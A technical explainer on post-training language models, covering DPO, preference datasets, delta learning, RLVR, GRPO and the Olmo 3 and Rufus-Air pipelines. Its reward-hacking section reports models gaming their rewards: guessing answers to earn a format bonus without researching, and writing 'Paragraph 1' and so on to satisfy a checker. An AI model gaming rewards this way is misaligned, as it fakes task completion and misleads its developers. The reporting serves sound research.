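The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, and the number $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the model could move to strange answers whose scores are unreliable, or keep repeating a single high-scoring answer.

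**Find the best model.** The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers, so the whole objective is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Now define a new model that multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective gives $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative, so the best $\pi$ is $\pi^*$.

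**Solve for the reward.** Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

**Put it into Bradley–Terry.** That model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice gives the DPO loss for one pair:

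$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO training needs only the model and a frozen copy of its starting version, and the model doesn't have to generate new answers as it learns. In tests on models of up to 6 billion weights, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as reinforcement learning at controlling the sentiment of text, summarizing posts and answering single questions.

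### A worked example

Suppose the starting model gives the chosen answer a natural log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −35. The model is then about 150 times as likely to produce the rejected answer. When training starts, the model being trained and the frozen copy are identical, so both ratios in the formula are 1 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$.

After some training with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen answer has risen to −38 and the rejected one has fallen to −40. The scaled margin is

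$$0.1 \times \big[(-38 + 40) - (-40 + 35)\big] = 0.1 \times (2 + 5) = 0.7$$

Since $\sigma(0.7)$ is 0.668, the loss is now 0.403. The chosen answer has become about seven times as likely as the rejected one. The loss would have started at 0.693 and fallen to 0.403 even if the model had favoured the chosen answer from the beginning, because the loss depends only on changes from the starting model.

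A pair has less effect on training as its margin grows. The effect is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which was 0.5 at the start and is now 0.33. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. With $\beta = 0.5$, the two log-probabilities need to move apart by only 1.4, instead of 7, to bring the loss to 0.403, so the pull weakens sooner. Values of $\beta$ are hard to compare across recipes. Ettinger and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5 for Olmo 3, but they divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. For a pair of 50-token answers, this is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.1 without the division. The division keeps long answers, whose log-probabilities add up over more tokens, from dominating the training.

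The loss can fall even if the chosen answer becomes less likely. If the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen from −40 to −42 and the rejected answer's from −35 to −44, the margin would again be 0.7 and the loss 0.403. Both answers would be less likely than before, and the probability they lost would have gone to answers that nobody had compared.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement and attributes it to pairs whose two answers are so similar that making one less likely also makes the other less likely. The probability can even shift to answers with the opposite meaning. In the paper's experiments, training a model to refuse unsafe requests could make it less likely to refuse. The remedy was to discard the pairs whose answers had the most similar internal representations in the model.

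### Pairs from human votes

In 2022, Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 pairs of replies. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at a time. For one part of the data, they picked the more helpful reply. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so a model trained on the dataset learns their intuitions.

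Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators rank models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, and in 2023 they released a first set of 33,000 conversations with votes. The prompts come from real users, but few visitors check an answer's facts before they vote, and long answers with many headings and lists tend to win. The operators later added a correction for length and formatting to the leaderboard, but a group that trains on the raw votes has to make its own correction.

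### Pairs from AI judges

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so most open groups now have a model judge the answers. UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues released in 2023, established this approach. A pool of 17 models answered more than 60,000 prompts, and GPT-4 scored the answers for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

Hugging Face used these scores to train Zephyr. For each prompt, its researchers used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. After DPO on these pairs, the 7-billion-weight model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, ahead of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model at 6.86. GPT-4 also grades MT-Bench, so some of Zephyr's lead may come from learning to write the kind of answers GPT-4 scores highly.

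For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues applied the method to about 271,000 prompts, with stronger models in the pool and GPT-4o as the judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judging alone cost about $10,000. DPO on these pairs raised the 8-billion-weight model's average over 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.0. Its score rose from 31.2 to 42.6 on the MATH problem set and from 12.2 to 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares the tested model's answers with those of a reference model. On PopQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, its score rose only from 29.6 to 30.3.

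An AI judge is a rough substitute for human opinion. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65 percent of the time, although two people don't agree with each other much more often. Unlike a crowd, a single judge repeats the same kind of mistake from pair to pair. The best-documented one is a bias toward longer answers. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs that Ettinger and colleagues made for Olmo 3, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. A model trained on such pairs becomes wordier as well as better.

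### How good the public pairs are

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (November 2025) compared five public preference datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They took two models that had been through the same SFT, trained each one on each dataset using DPO with identical settings, and averaged the results over 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and programming. The last row of the table shows results for a mix they assembled from the five datasets.

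| Preference data | Size | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer2 (human ratings) | 10,681 prompts | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO mix | 44,218 pairs | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| Tülu 3's pairs | 272,898 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix | 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

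Tülu 3's set did best of the original five, but it is also by far the largest and contains much of UltraFeedback. The one set with human ratings barely improved either model, but it is so small that this is weak evidence about human ratings.

Djuhera and colleagues scored all the answers in the five datasets with a separate reward model, FsfairX. In four of the datasets, FsfairX scored the rejected answer higher in 20 to 30 percent of pairs. The exception was Code-Preference-Pairs, whose maker had produced the rejected answers by planting bugs in working programs. Even there, the two programs in some pairs do the same thing, and the chosen one just has more comments.

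Other pairs are close to useless because the two answers are equally good. This is the main weakness of the HelpSteer2 pairs, whose score differences cluster around zero. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 sometimes gave both answers the same score, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Weak prompts are another problem, and a judge model rated 35 percent of HelpSteer2's prompts as average or worse, usually because they lacked context or did not make clear what the user wanted.

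Some of the 20 to 30 percent may not be errors. FsfairX was trained partly on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, so its scores partly reflect the preferences of Anthropic's crowdworkers and GPT-4. A second reward model gave similar results, but it may have similar biases. Some of HelpSteer2's problems also come from how the study built its pairs. NVIDIA's annotators had rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Djuhera and colleagues turned those ratings into pairs by comparing mean scores, which treats verbosity as a merit.

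Djuhera and colleagues got better evidence by retraining models on filtered data from the newer HelpSteer3. When they kept only the pairs whose order the reward model confirmed, the average score rose by 0.7 points for the Llama model and 0.4 for the Qwen model, although each had less data. When they kept only the pairs with the largest differences in reward, the averages fell by 1.1 and 0.7 points. Removing doubtful pairs seems to help a little, but filtering only by the size of the difference removes too much data.

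To build UltraMix, they kept pairs with a clear prompt, a confirmed order and a chosen answer that scored reasonably well within its dataset, and then removed duplicates. This left 170,000 pairs, which gave the Llama model almost the same average as Tülu 3's full set (54.2 against 54.0) but lower scores in programming, mathematics and instruction following. They added back 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs, and then 3,000 questions and reasoning tasks with less polished prompts. The final mix had 30 percent fewer pairs than Tülu 3's set but beat it by 2.1 points on the Llama model and 2.5 on the Qwen model, and it came first on all six other models they tried.

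These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Djuhera and colleagues adjusted the mix after seeing its scores on the same tests. The Llama model gained most on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Some of UltraFeedback's prompts came from that test, so an unfiltered copy would put test questions into the mix. Without TruthfulQA, the Llama model's lead shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.7, which is still a useful gain from data anyone can download.

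### Delta learning: pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

A group can also create preference pairs without a judge by having one model write all the chosen answers and a weaker model write all the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues call this delta learning, after the delta, or difference in quality, between the two answers. They argue that this can work even when both answers are worse than what the model in training already produces, as long as one is better than the other.

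They showed the principle by counting the bold headings in an answer, a measure unrelated to quality. A 3-billion-weight Llama model used 5.9 on average. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. When they used DPO to make the model prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs brought the average down to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. The model had learned from the pairs whether to use more or fewer headings, but not where to stop. Length bias works the same way. If the chosen answers are usually longer, the model can write answers longer than any it was shown.

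Geng and colleagues then replaced Tülu 3's judged pairs with pairs made without a judge. They kept the prompts and the starting model, but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The 3-billion-weight model was only about as good as the model in training (57.5 against 57.2 on average across the 11 tests), but DPO on these pairs raised the trained model's average to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 reached with Tülu 3's expensive data. Pairs from the 1.5-billion and 0.5-billion-weight models, both much weaker than the model in training, still raised its average to 59.3.

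One likely reason is that small models from the same family share many faults. These shared faults largely cancel when the answers are compared, leaving mostly what the larger model does better. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler model. There, a student model usually improves by preferring a weak teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's, because the teachers' errors rarely line up with the student's own in a problem with many dimensions.

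Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, results improved as the gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two combinations made the trained model worse. Both used the 72-billion-weight model's answers as the chosen ones, with rejected answers from the 32-billion-weight model in one and the 14-billion-weight model in the other. In both cases, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers fell together. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

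Delta learning makes preference data far cheaper, but a group that uses it still depends on stronger models. The starting model had already been through SFT on data that included GPT-4o's answers, and the Qwen models are finished chat models that Alibaba had trained and released. The method assumes that the larger model's answer in each pair is better, rather than having anyone judge the two. GPT-4o agreed with this ranking in 80.5 percent of cases. The assumption is reasonable for mathematics but weaker for tone or contested questions, where the trained model moves towards whatever distinguishes Alibaba's larger models from its smaller ones.

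### Preference training in Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues used delta learning for Olmo 3 Think when imitation stopped working. They reused the Qwen3 32B answers that had failed as SFT data, had Qwen3 0.6B answer the same prompts, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the 32B model's answers. The table shows the average over ten tests, and the scores on four of them, for a development version of the 7-billion-weight model. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

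| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| After more SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs instead | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 32B (chosen answers) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected answers) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 55.8 | 62.3 |

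Training the model to copy the chosen answers lowered its score by 5.8 points, while training it to prefer those same answers over worse ones raised its score by 2.6. The gains were in mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. Instruction following fell by 4.5 points, perhaps because two answers that differ mainly in the quality of their reasoning teach the model little about word limits and formats.

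DPO also improved the model's chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. That chance should have stayed about the same if training had only made the model more consistent at problems it could already solve sometimes. Ettinger and colleagues take the improvement as evidence of new ability, although the model might have found the same solutions before DPO if given a few hundred attempts.

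Training on more pairs does not always improve a model's scores. In experiments for the Instruct version, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell, while AIME scores kept rising for longer. The team therefore tuned the amount of data, and used 150,000 pairs for the smaller Think model and 200,000 for the larger one.

Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday chat, answers without writing out its reasoning first. The team wanted judged pairs for this version as well, and first updated the Tülu 3 method with GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models in the pool. Training on the resulting data raised the average score on nine tests from 51.9 to 55.4, but the older pairs from OLMo 2 had already reached 55.5. The newer models were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. Always including weak models in the pool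 raised the average to 56.3, and using the worst answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4.

Pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B alone reached 57.6, and both kinds together reached 60.4. About two-thirds of the last improvement came from one test, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The evidence that the two kinds of pair complement each other across tests is therefore weaker than it appears from the average.

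For chat, the team also added 10,000 pairs of multi-turn conversations. In half of them, a model extended an existing prompt with follow-up requests. In the other half, the earlier turns were related questions or paraphrases of the prompt. The two conversations in each pair differ only in the last reply, so any difference in quality comes from that reply. GPT-4o or Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen replies, and GPT-3.5 or Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones.

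The other change was to drop chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. Qwen3 32B writes longer answers than its small sibling, so the pairs made without a judge were as biased towards length as the GPT-judged ones. The change made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its scores in mathematics, where longer working helps. When the researchers tried the two versions side by side, they almost always preferred the one with shorter answers, so they chose it. This was the most direct human judgement in the preference stage, since the pairs came from GPT-4.1's scores and from differences between models.

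The model with shorter answers also scored higher after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that a concise model gets more done within the 8,000 tokens that training allowed for each answer. In a separate test on the 7-billion-weight Think model, they checked whether the preference stage improved results. The model averaged 70.1 after SFT, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, 72.7 with DPO added and 74.1 with DPO followed by reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

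## Reinforcement learning with checked answers and reward models

SFT and DPO use answers that a person or a model wrote before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, and each one receives a reward. Developers no longer need example answers, but they need a way to score the new ones. A short program can score answers to a mathematics problem with a known result. For work that a program can't score, such as a poem, open recipes use a reward model.

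### A program that checks each attempt

Lambert and colleagues coined the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in the Tülu 3 paper, although others had already trained models on checked mathematics answers. They kept the objective that DPO starts from, which is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In place of the hidden reward, they put a simple rule:

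$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The training set contained about 30,000 prompts. Some came from the training portions of MATH and GSM8K (a set of school math word problems). For these, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. Other prompts combined ordinary instructions with exact conditions, such as a required keyword, and a function tested each condition.

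At each step, the model attempts a batch of problems and the program marks every attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Lambert and colleagues used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also requires a value model to predict each attempt's reward. PPO makes an attempt more likely if its reward exceeds the prediction and less likely if it falls short.

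The first results were modest. On the 8-billion-weight model, RLVR raised GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6, MATH from 42.0 to 43.7 and IFEval from 81.1 to 82.4. The average over all tests rose by only 0.4 points, and the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The 70-billion-weight model gained less than a point on MATH and IFEval and nothing on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5. The largest gain came on the 405-billion-weight model, whose MATH score rose from 59.9 to 67.3. The training problems closely resembled the test problems, so these gains are weak evidence of better mathematical ability in general.

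DeepSeek's R1 model gave the method a much larger role two months later, in January 2025. According to Lambert and Timbers, R1 made reinforcement learning the main driver of post-training, and SFT was used to spread and refine what reinforcement learning produced.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from its earlier work on mathematics. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes GRPO as a way to cut the cost of training by doing without the value model. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the group's average reward serves as the prediction. For $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

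$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model gets 2 of 8 attempts right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times 0.75}=0.433$. Each right attempt scores $0.75/0.433=+1.73$ and each wrong one scores $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. (Some versions divide by 7 instead of 8 when computing the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) If the model gets 7 of 8 right, each right attempt scores +0.38 and the wrong one scores −2.65. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and there is no signal.

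Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so if a correct solution includes a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. The difference between useful and useless steps shows only over many attempts.

The update itself maximizes an expression like this one, a simplified form of the objective that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\Big)$$

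Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The clip removes the incentive to move a probability too far based on one batch. With $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.2$, for example, the incentive to raise the probability of a token from a successful attempt ends once that probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.12.

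### What the variants change

Ettinger and colleagues made several changes to GRPO. They clipped increases in a token's probability slightly less tightly than decreases, which leaves more room for unlikely tokens to become likelier. They dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They also averaged the loss over all the tokens in a batch, because averaging within each answer first gives a token in a long answer less weight than a token in a short one.

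The most important change for the examples above is dropping the division by the standard deviation. The division gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. A lone success among eight attempts scores +2.65 with the division and +0.88 without it, while a success in an evenly split group scores +1 with it and +0.5 without it.

The division does more harm when the rewards are unreliable. For the web-search stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues had a judge model give partial credit. If the judge marks one of 16 answers 0.1 higher than the other fifteen, that answer scores +3.75, the same as a single correct answer among fifteen wrong ones. A small grading error can therefore count as much as a solved problem. They trained two versions that differed only in this division, and the one without it stayed about six points ahead on questions held back from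 training.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) replaces the separate ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole answer, and clips the answer as a unit. This helps with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The software that generates the attempts and the software that trains the model can send the same token to different experts, which makes that token's ratio unreliable. Verma credits GSPO with preventing the training collapses this mismatch causes. Chang and colleagues used GSPO for the first two reinforcement learning stages and plain or modified GRPO for the rest. They also recorded which experts each token used during generation and forced the same choice during training.

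### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

In GRPO, a problem is useful for training only when the model gets some attempts right and others wrong. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages in a group of eight add up (ignoring their signs) to 4 when half the attempts are right, 1.75 when one or seven are right, and 0 when all or none are. If a model solves a problem 98 percent of the time, all eight attempts will be right in 85 percent of groups. If it solves a problem 1 percent of the time, all eight will be wrong in 92 percent of groups. Generating the attempts takes more compute than training on them. For the larger Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues used 20 machines to write answers and 8 to train on them.

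Developers therefore test each problem before training on it. For the smaller Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and dropped every prompt with more than five correct answers. Chang and colleagues used a different filter for each stage of Rufus-Air.

In the reasoning stage, they dropped problems that the model solved more than 80 percent of the time or never solved. They also dropped those that a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, never solved, because the reference answer might be wrong. They repeated the difficulty filter during training, drawing 1,024 problems to fill each batch of 256. Because the limits stayed fixed while the model improved, easy problems dropped out and problems that had been too hard became usable, which created an unplanned curriculum.

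For programming, they dropped problems that the model solved in all four trial attempts but kept those it never solved. Keeping the unsolved problems is reasonable because training gave each problem 64 attempts. If the model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, it will fail all four trials 81 percent of the time, but it will succeed at least once in 64 attempts 96 percent of the time.

The web-search stage had the strictest filter, since one attempt can involve 100 searches and page visits. Chang and colleagues first removed about a quarter of the questions, which the model had answered from memory at least once in eight attempts. With search tools, the model then solved 31.4 percent of the questions every time and never solved 15.5 percent. They kept only those it solved one, two or three times out of eight, which reduced 36,614 candidates to about 2,200.

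Chang and colleagues believe that the quality of this filtering mattered more to the reasoning stage than the choice of algorithm.

### The seven stages of Rufus-Air

Each stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced. Each change in the table is the difference between the model just before the stage and the model just after it.

| Stage | Training tasks | What sets the reward | Measured change |
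|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasoning | Drawn from 121,161 mathematics, science and puzzle problems | Answer-matching and puzzle-checking programs | GPQA 68.2 to 73.5; AIME 2025 90.8 to 88.0; AIME 2026 90.0 to 87.4 |
| 2. Programming | 29,405 problems | Tests run on the code | LiveCodeBench 68.6 to 75.9 |
| 3. Instruction following | 14,000 prompts and 13,000 conversations | Programs, and a judge model where no program works | Multi-Challenge 31.1 to 55.8; IFBench 63.8 to 77.8 |
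| 4. General tool use | About 2,000 tasks | A program that inspects the final database | MCP-Atlas 35.0 to 42.8; Tau2-Retail 74.0 to 83.8 |
| 5. Software work | About 4,000 tasks | Tests run on the finished work | SWE-bench Verified 65.6 to 67.8; Terminal-Bench 2.1 38.8 to 40.2 |
| 6. Web search | About 2,200 questions | A judge model with the correct answer | BrowseComp 34.2 to 37.2; Seal-0 48.6 to 54.0 |
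| 7. Open-ended chat | 75,815 prompts | A reward model | Arena-Hard v2: hard prompts 83.1 to 89.1, creative writing 38.6 to 53.0 |

Mathematics makes up almost half the reasoning problems. Most prompts ask for a short final answer in a marked box, so a program can find it and compare it with the correct one. To discourage rambling, Chang and colleagues reduced the reward for any answer longer than the shortest correct one in its group.

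The losses of 2.6 to 2.8 points on AIME are within noise, since a single problem is worth 3.3 points. The gain of 5.3 points on GPQA is also uncertain. After the programming stage, the score was back at 67.9, and the model from the instruction-following stage scored 71.1 in one evaluation and 73.4 in another. The finished Rufus-Air scores 75.6, so the pipeline as a whole improved the GPQA score, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reasoning stage.

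**Programming.** A program had to pass every test, up to 50 per problem, to earn any reward. At first, between 11 and 28 percent of the attempts in a batch hit the 64,000-token limit and were excluded from training. Doubling the limit nearly eliminated these cases, and scores kept rising. Chang and colleagues kept the version from the run with the highest LiveCodeBench score, so the 7.3-point gain on that test probably slightly overstates the improvement.

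**Instruction following.** Each of the 14,000 single prompts sets two to six conditions, such as a number of paragraphs or a word to use exactly once. In the 13,000 conversations, a model plays a user who revises earlier requests and adds distractions to cause mistakes. The judge model checks conditions such as whether a menu accounts for an allergy the user mentioned several turns earlier. An answer earns a reward only if it meets every condition. This stage produced the largest gain of the pipeline, 24.7 points on Multi-Challenge. It also raised the IFBench score by 14 points, which is good evidence that the model learned a general skill, because IFBench is meant to test unfamiliar types of conditions.

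**General tool use.** Each task belongs to a simulated service with its own database and about 35 tools. A task in a simulated music service, for example, might be to make a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. The program checks only the state of the database when the model finishes, so any route to the right result counts. Training on these simulated services also improved results on MCP-Atlas, whose tasks use real tool servers, and on Tau2-Retail, which tests customer service with a simulated customer.

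**Software work.** The model works in an isolated virtual machine, where it can only run commands, and its reward depends on the task's own tests. Some attempts failed because the machine did not start. Chang and colleagues excluded these when averaging each group's rewards, since a false zero would make the other attempts look better than they were. They stopped the run when their computing budget ran out, so the small gains (2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.4 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work) do not show how much the method could achieve.

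**Web search.** The model breaks a question into parts, searches, reads pages and combines what it finds. Qwen3-32B scores the final answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct one. Chang and colleagues tested the model on BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts, and Seal-0, which contains questions on which search results conflict. They used a different search engine from the one used in training, so the results don't just reflect adaptation to one engine's quirks.

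### Reward hacking and the order of the stages

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. In an early version of the web-search stage, Chang and colleagues gave the model a bonus for putting its final answer in the required box. The model learned to skip the research and put a guess in the box, because even a wrong guess earned the bonus. They removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls before an answer could earn a positive reward. The model can still answer from memory and make two irrelevant searches, so they read samples of its attempts to look for this.

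Models can also hack programs that check answers. When Lambert and colleagues trained a model to meet exact conditions, with a very weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, it satisfied the checker with meaningless text. They then used a stronger penalty, at a setting they did not consider over-optimized. Asked to give the length of a pen in five paragraphs, the model answered with the words "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on, which can satisfy a program that counts paragraphs.

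When a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward, the reward keeps rising, so the training curve looks healthy. Verma mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Developers need a separate test to detect the problem.

Some reward hacking comes from rewarding too many things at once. When Chang and colleagues added optional conditions to the instruction-following stage, about ten per prompt, the model wrote long, repetitive answers that touched on as many of them as possible. When they used only the necessary conditions, the model's final answers got shorter during training, because padding earned no reward and could violate a condition.

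These cases show why Rufus-Air puts the rewards that are hardest to game first. Starting with reasoning training also prepares the model for later stages. Chang and colleagues found that the instruction-following stage gained more when it started from the reasoning-trained model than from the SFT model, especially on the most complex instructions, where a model has to work out how several conditions fit together before it can satisfy them all. They did not compare complete pipelines in different orders, and they present theirs as one that worked, not as the best one.

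### Training against a reward model

A reward model usually starts as a chat model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, and train it on preference pairs. The loss comes straight from the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A reward model's training loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Lambert and colleagues trained a reward model with 8 billion weights on Tülu 3's preference pairs. This took nine hours on eight processors, compared with 65 hours for the reinforcement learning. They used the reward model mainly as the starting point for PPO's value model. When they added its scores to the answer-checking program's output, the results became noisier.

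Chang and colleagues downloaded an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion weights, for the final stage of Rufus-Air instead of training their own. This stage is for qualities that have no checker, such as good creative writing or a pleasant tone. The answers had also grown longer during earlier training without becoming more useful, and they had not been checked for harmful or incoherent text at any earlier stage.

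The prompts came from HH-RLHF, but its replies and labels were not used. The model wrote its own replies, the reward model scored them, and a penalty reduced positive scores for replies that were too long. DPO would have limited the model to learning from comparisons between replies in a fixed dataset.

The tests for this stage come from Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the model's answer to each prompt beats one from an early version of GPT-4. The win rate rose by 6.0 points on the hard prompts and by 14.4 on creative writing. Rufus-Air still scored only 53.0 on creative writing, compared with 60.3 for GLM-4.5-Air, the original developer's own chat model. AI models provide both the reward and the test scores, so these gains are weaker evidence of what human readers would prefer than passing a test suite is of working code.

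Chang and colleagues also report three failures with public prompt sets:

- Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts damaged other skills, most visibly programming and instruction following. They then removed the examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate replies, which left 75,815 of 112,052.
- HelpSteer3 has more varied and complex prompts, but the reward model could not score answers to them consistently. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
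- Prompts about instruction following and tool use did not suit this stage at all, because the reward model could not tell whether an answer met a complex set of conditions.

Varied prompts, usually an advantage in SFT, helped here only to the extent that the reward model could judge the answers. A 2022 dataset of short, simple chats worked best. Someone choosing prompts by quality alone would probably have picked HelpSteer3 instead.

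A reward model's scores are hard to compare across different kinds of prompt, because the loss depends only on differences between scores and so sets no natural zero. The chosen replies in HH-RLHF average −4.2, while the rejected replies in a set of votes from Chatbot Arena average +12.1. Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets by these numbers.

### Reinforcement learning in Olmo 3

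Ettinger and colleagues trained on all their tasks together instead of one after another. The training set for Olmo 3 Think has 104,869 prompts, with 30,186 each for mathematics and precise instructions, 23,110 for programming and 21,387 for general chat. Programs check the answers to the first three kinds. For chat, Qwen3 32B gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer.

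Mixing tasks gives some protection against reward hacking. When the team trained only on exact conditions, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores, because nothing rewarded a readable answer. Training on the mix reached a similar IFEval score and kept AlpacaEval high. The mixed-task model earned less reward in each subject than models trained on that subject alone, but did as well or better on the tests. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that some of the extra reward in the single-subject runs came from hacking.

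The clearest gains for the Think models were in following instructions. IFBench scores rose from 28.3 to 41.6 for the 7-billion-weight model and from 34.4 to 47.6 for the larger one. The team then continued reinforcement learning on the larger model and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, which scores 68.1 on IFBench.

The larger Instruct model improved most in mathematics. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 23.3 to 57.9 and its MATH score from 86.6 to 93.4. Training on the mix did not fully protect its chat quality, as its AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8. Other scores also fell, including PopQA (28.5 to 25.0).

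### New skills or better use of old ones

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it never solves. This suggests that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already sometimes do. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this under certain conditions.

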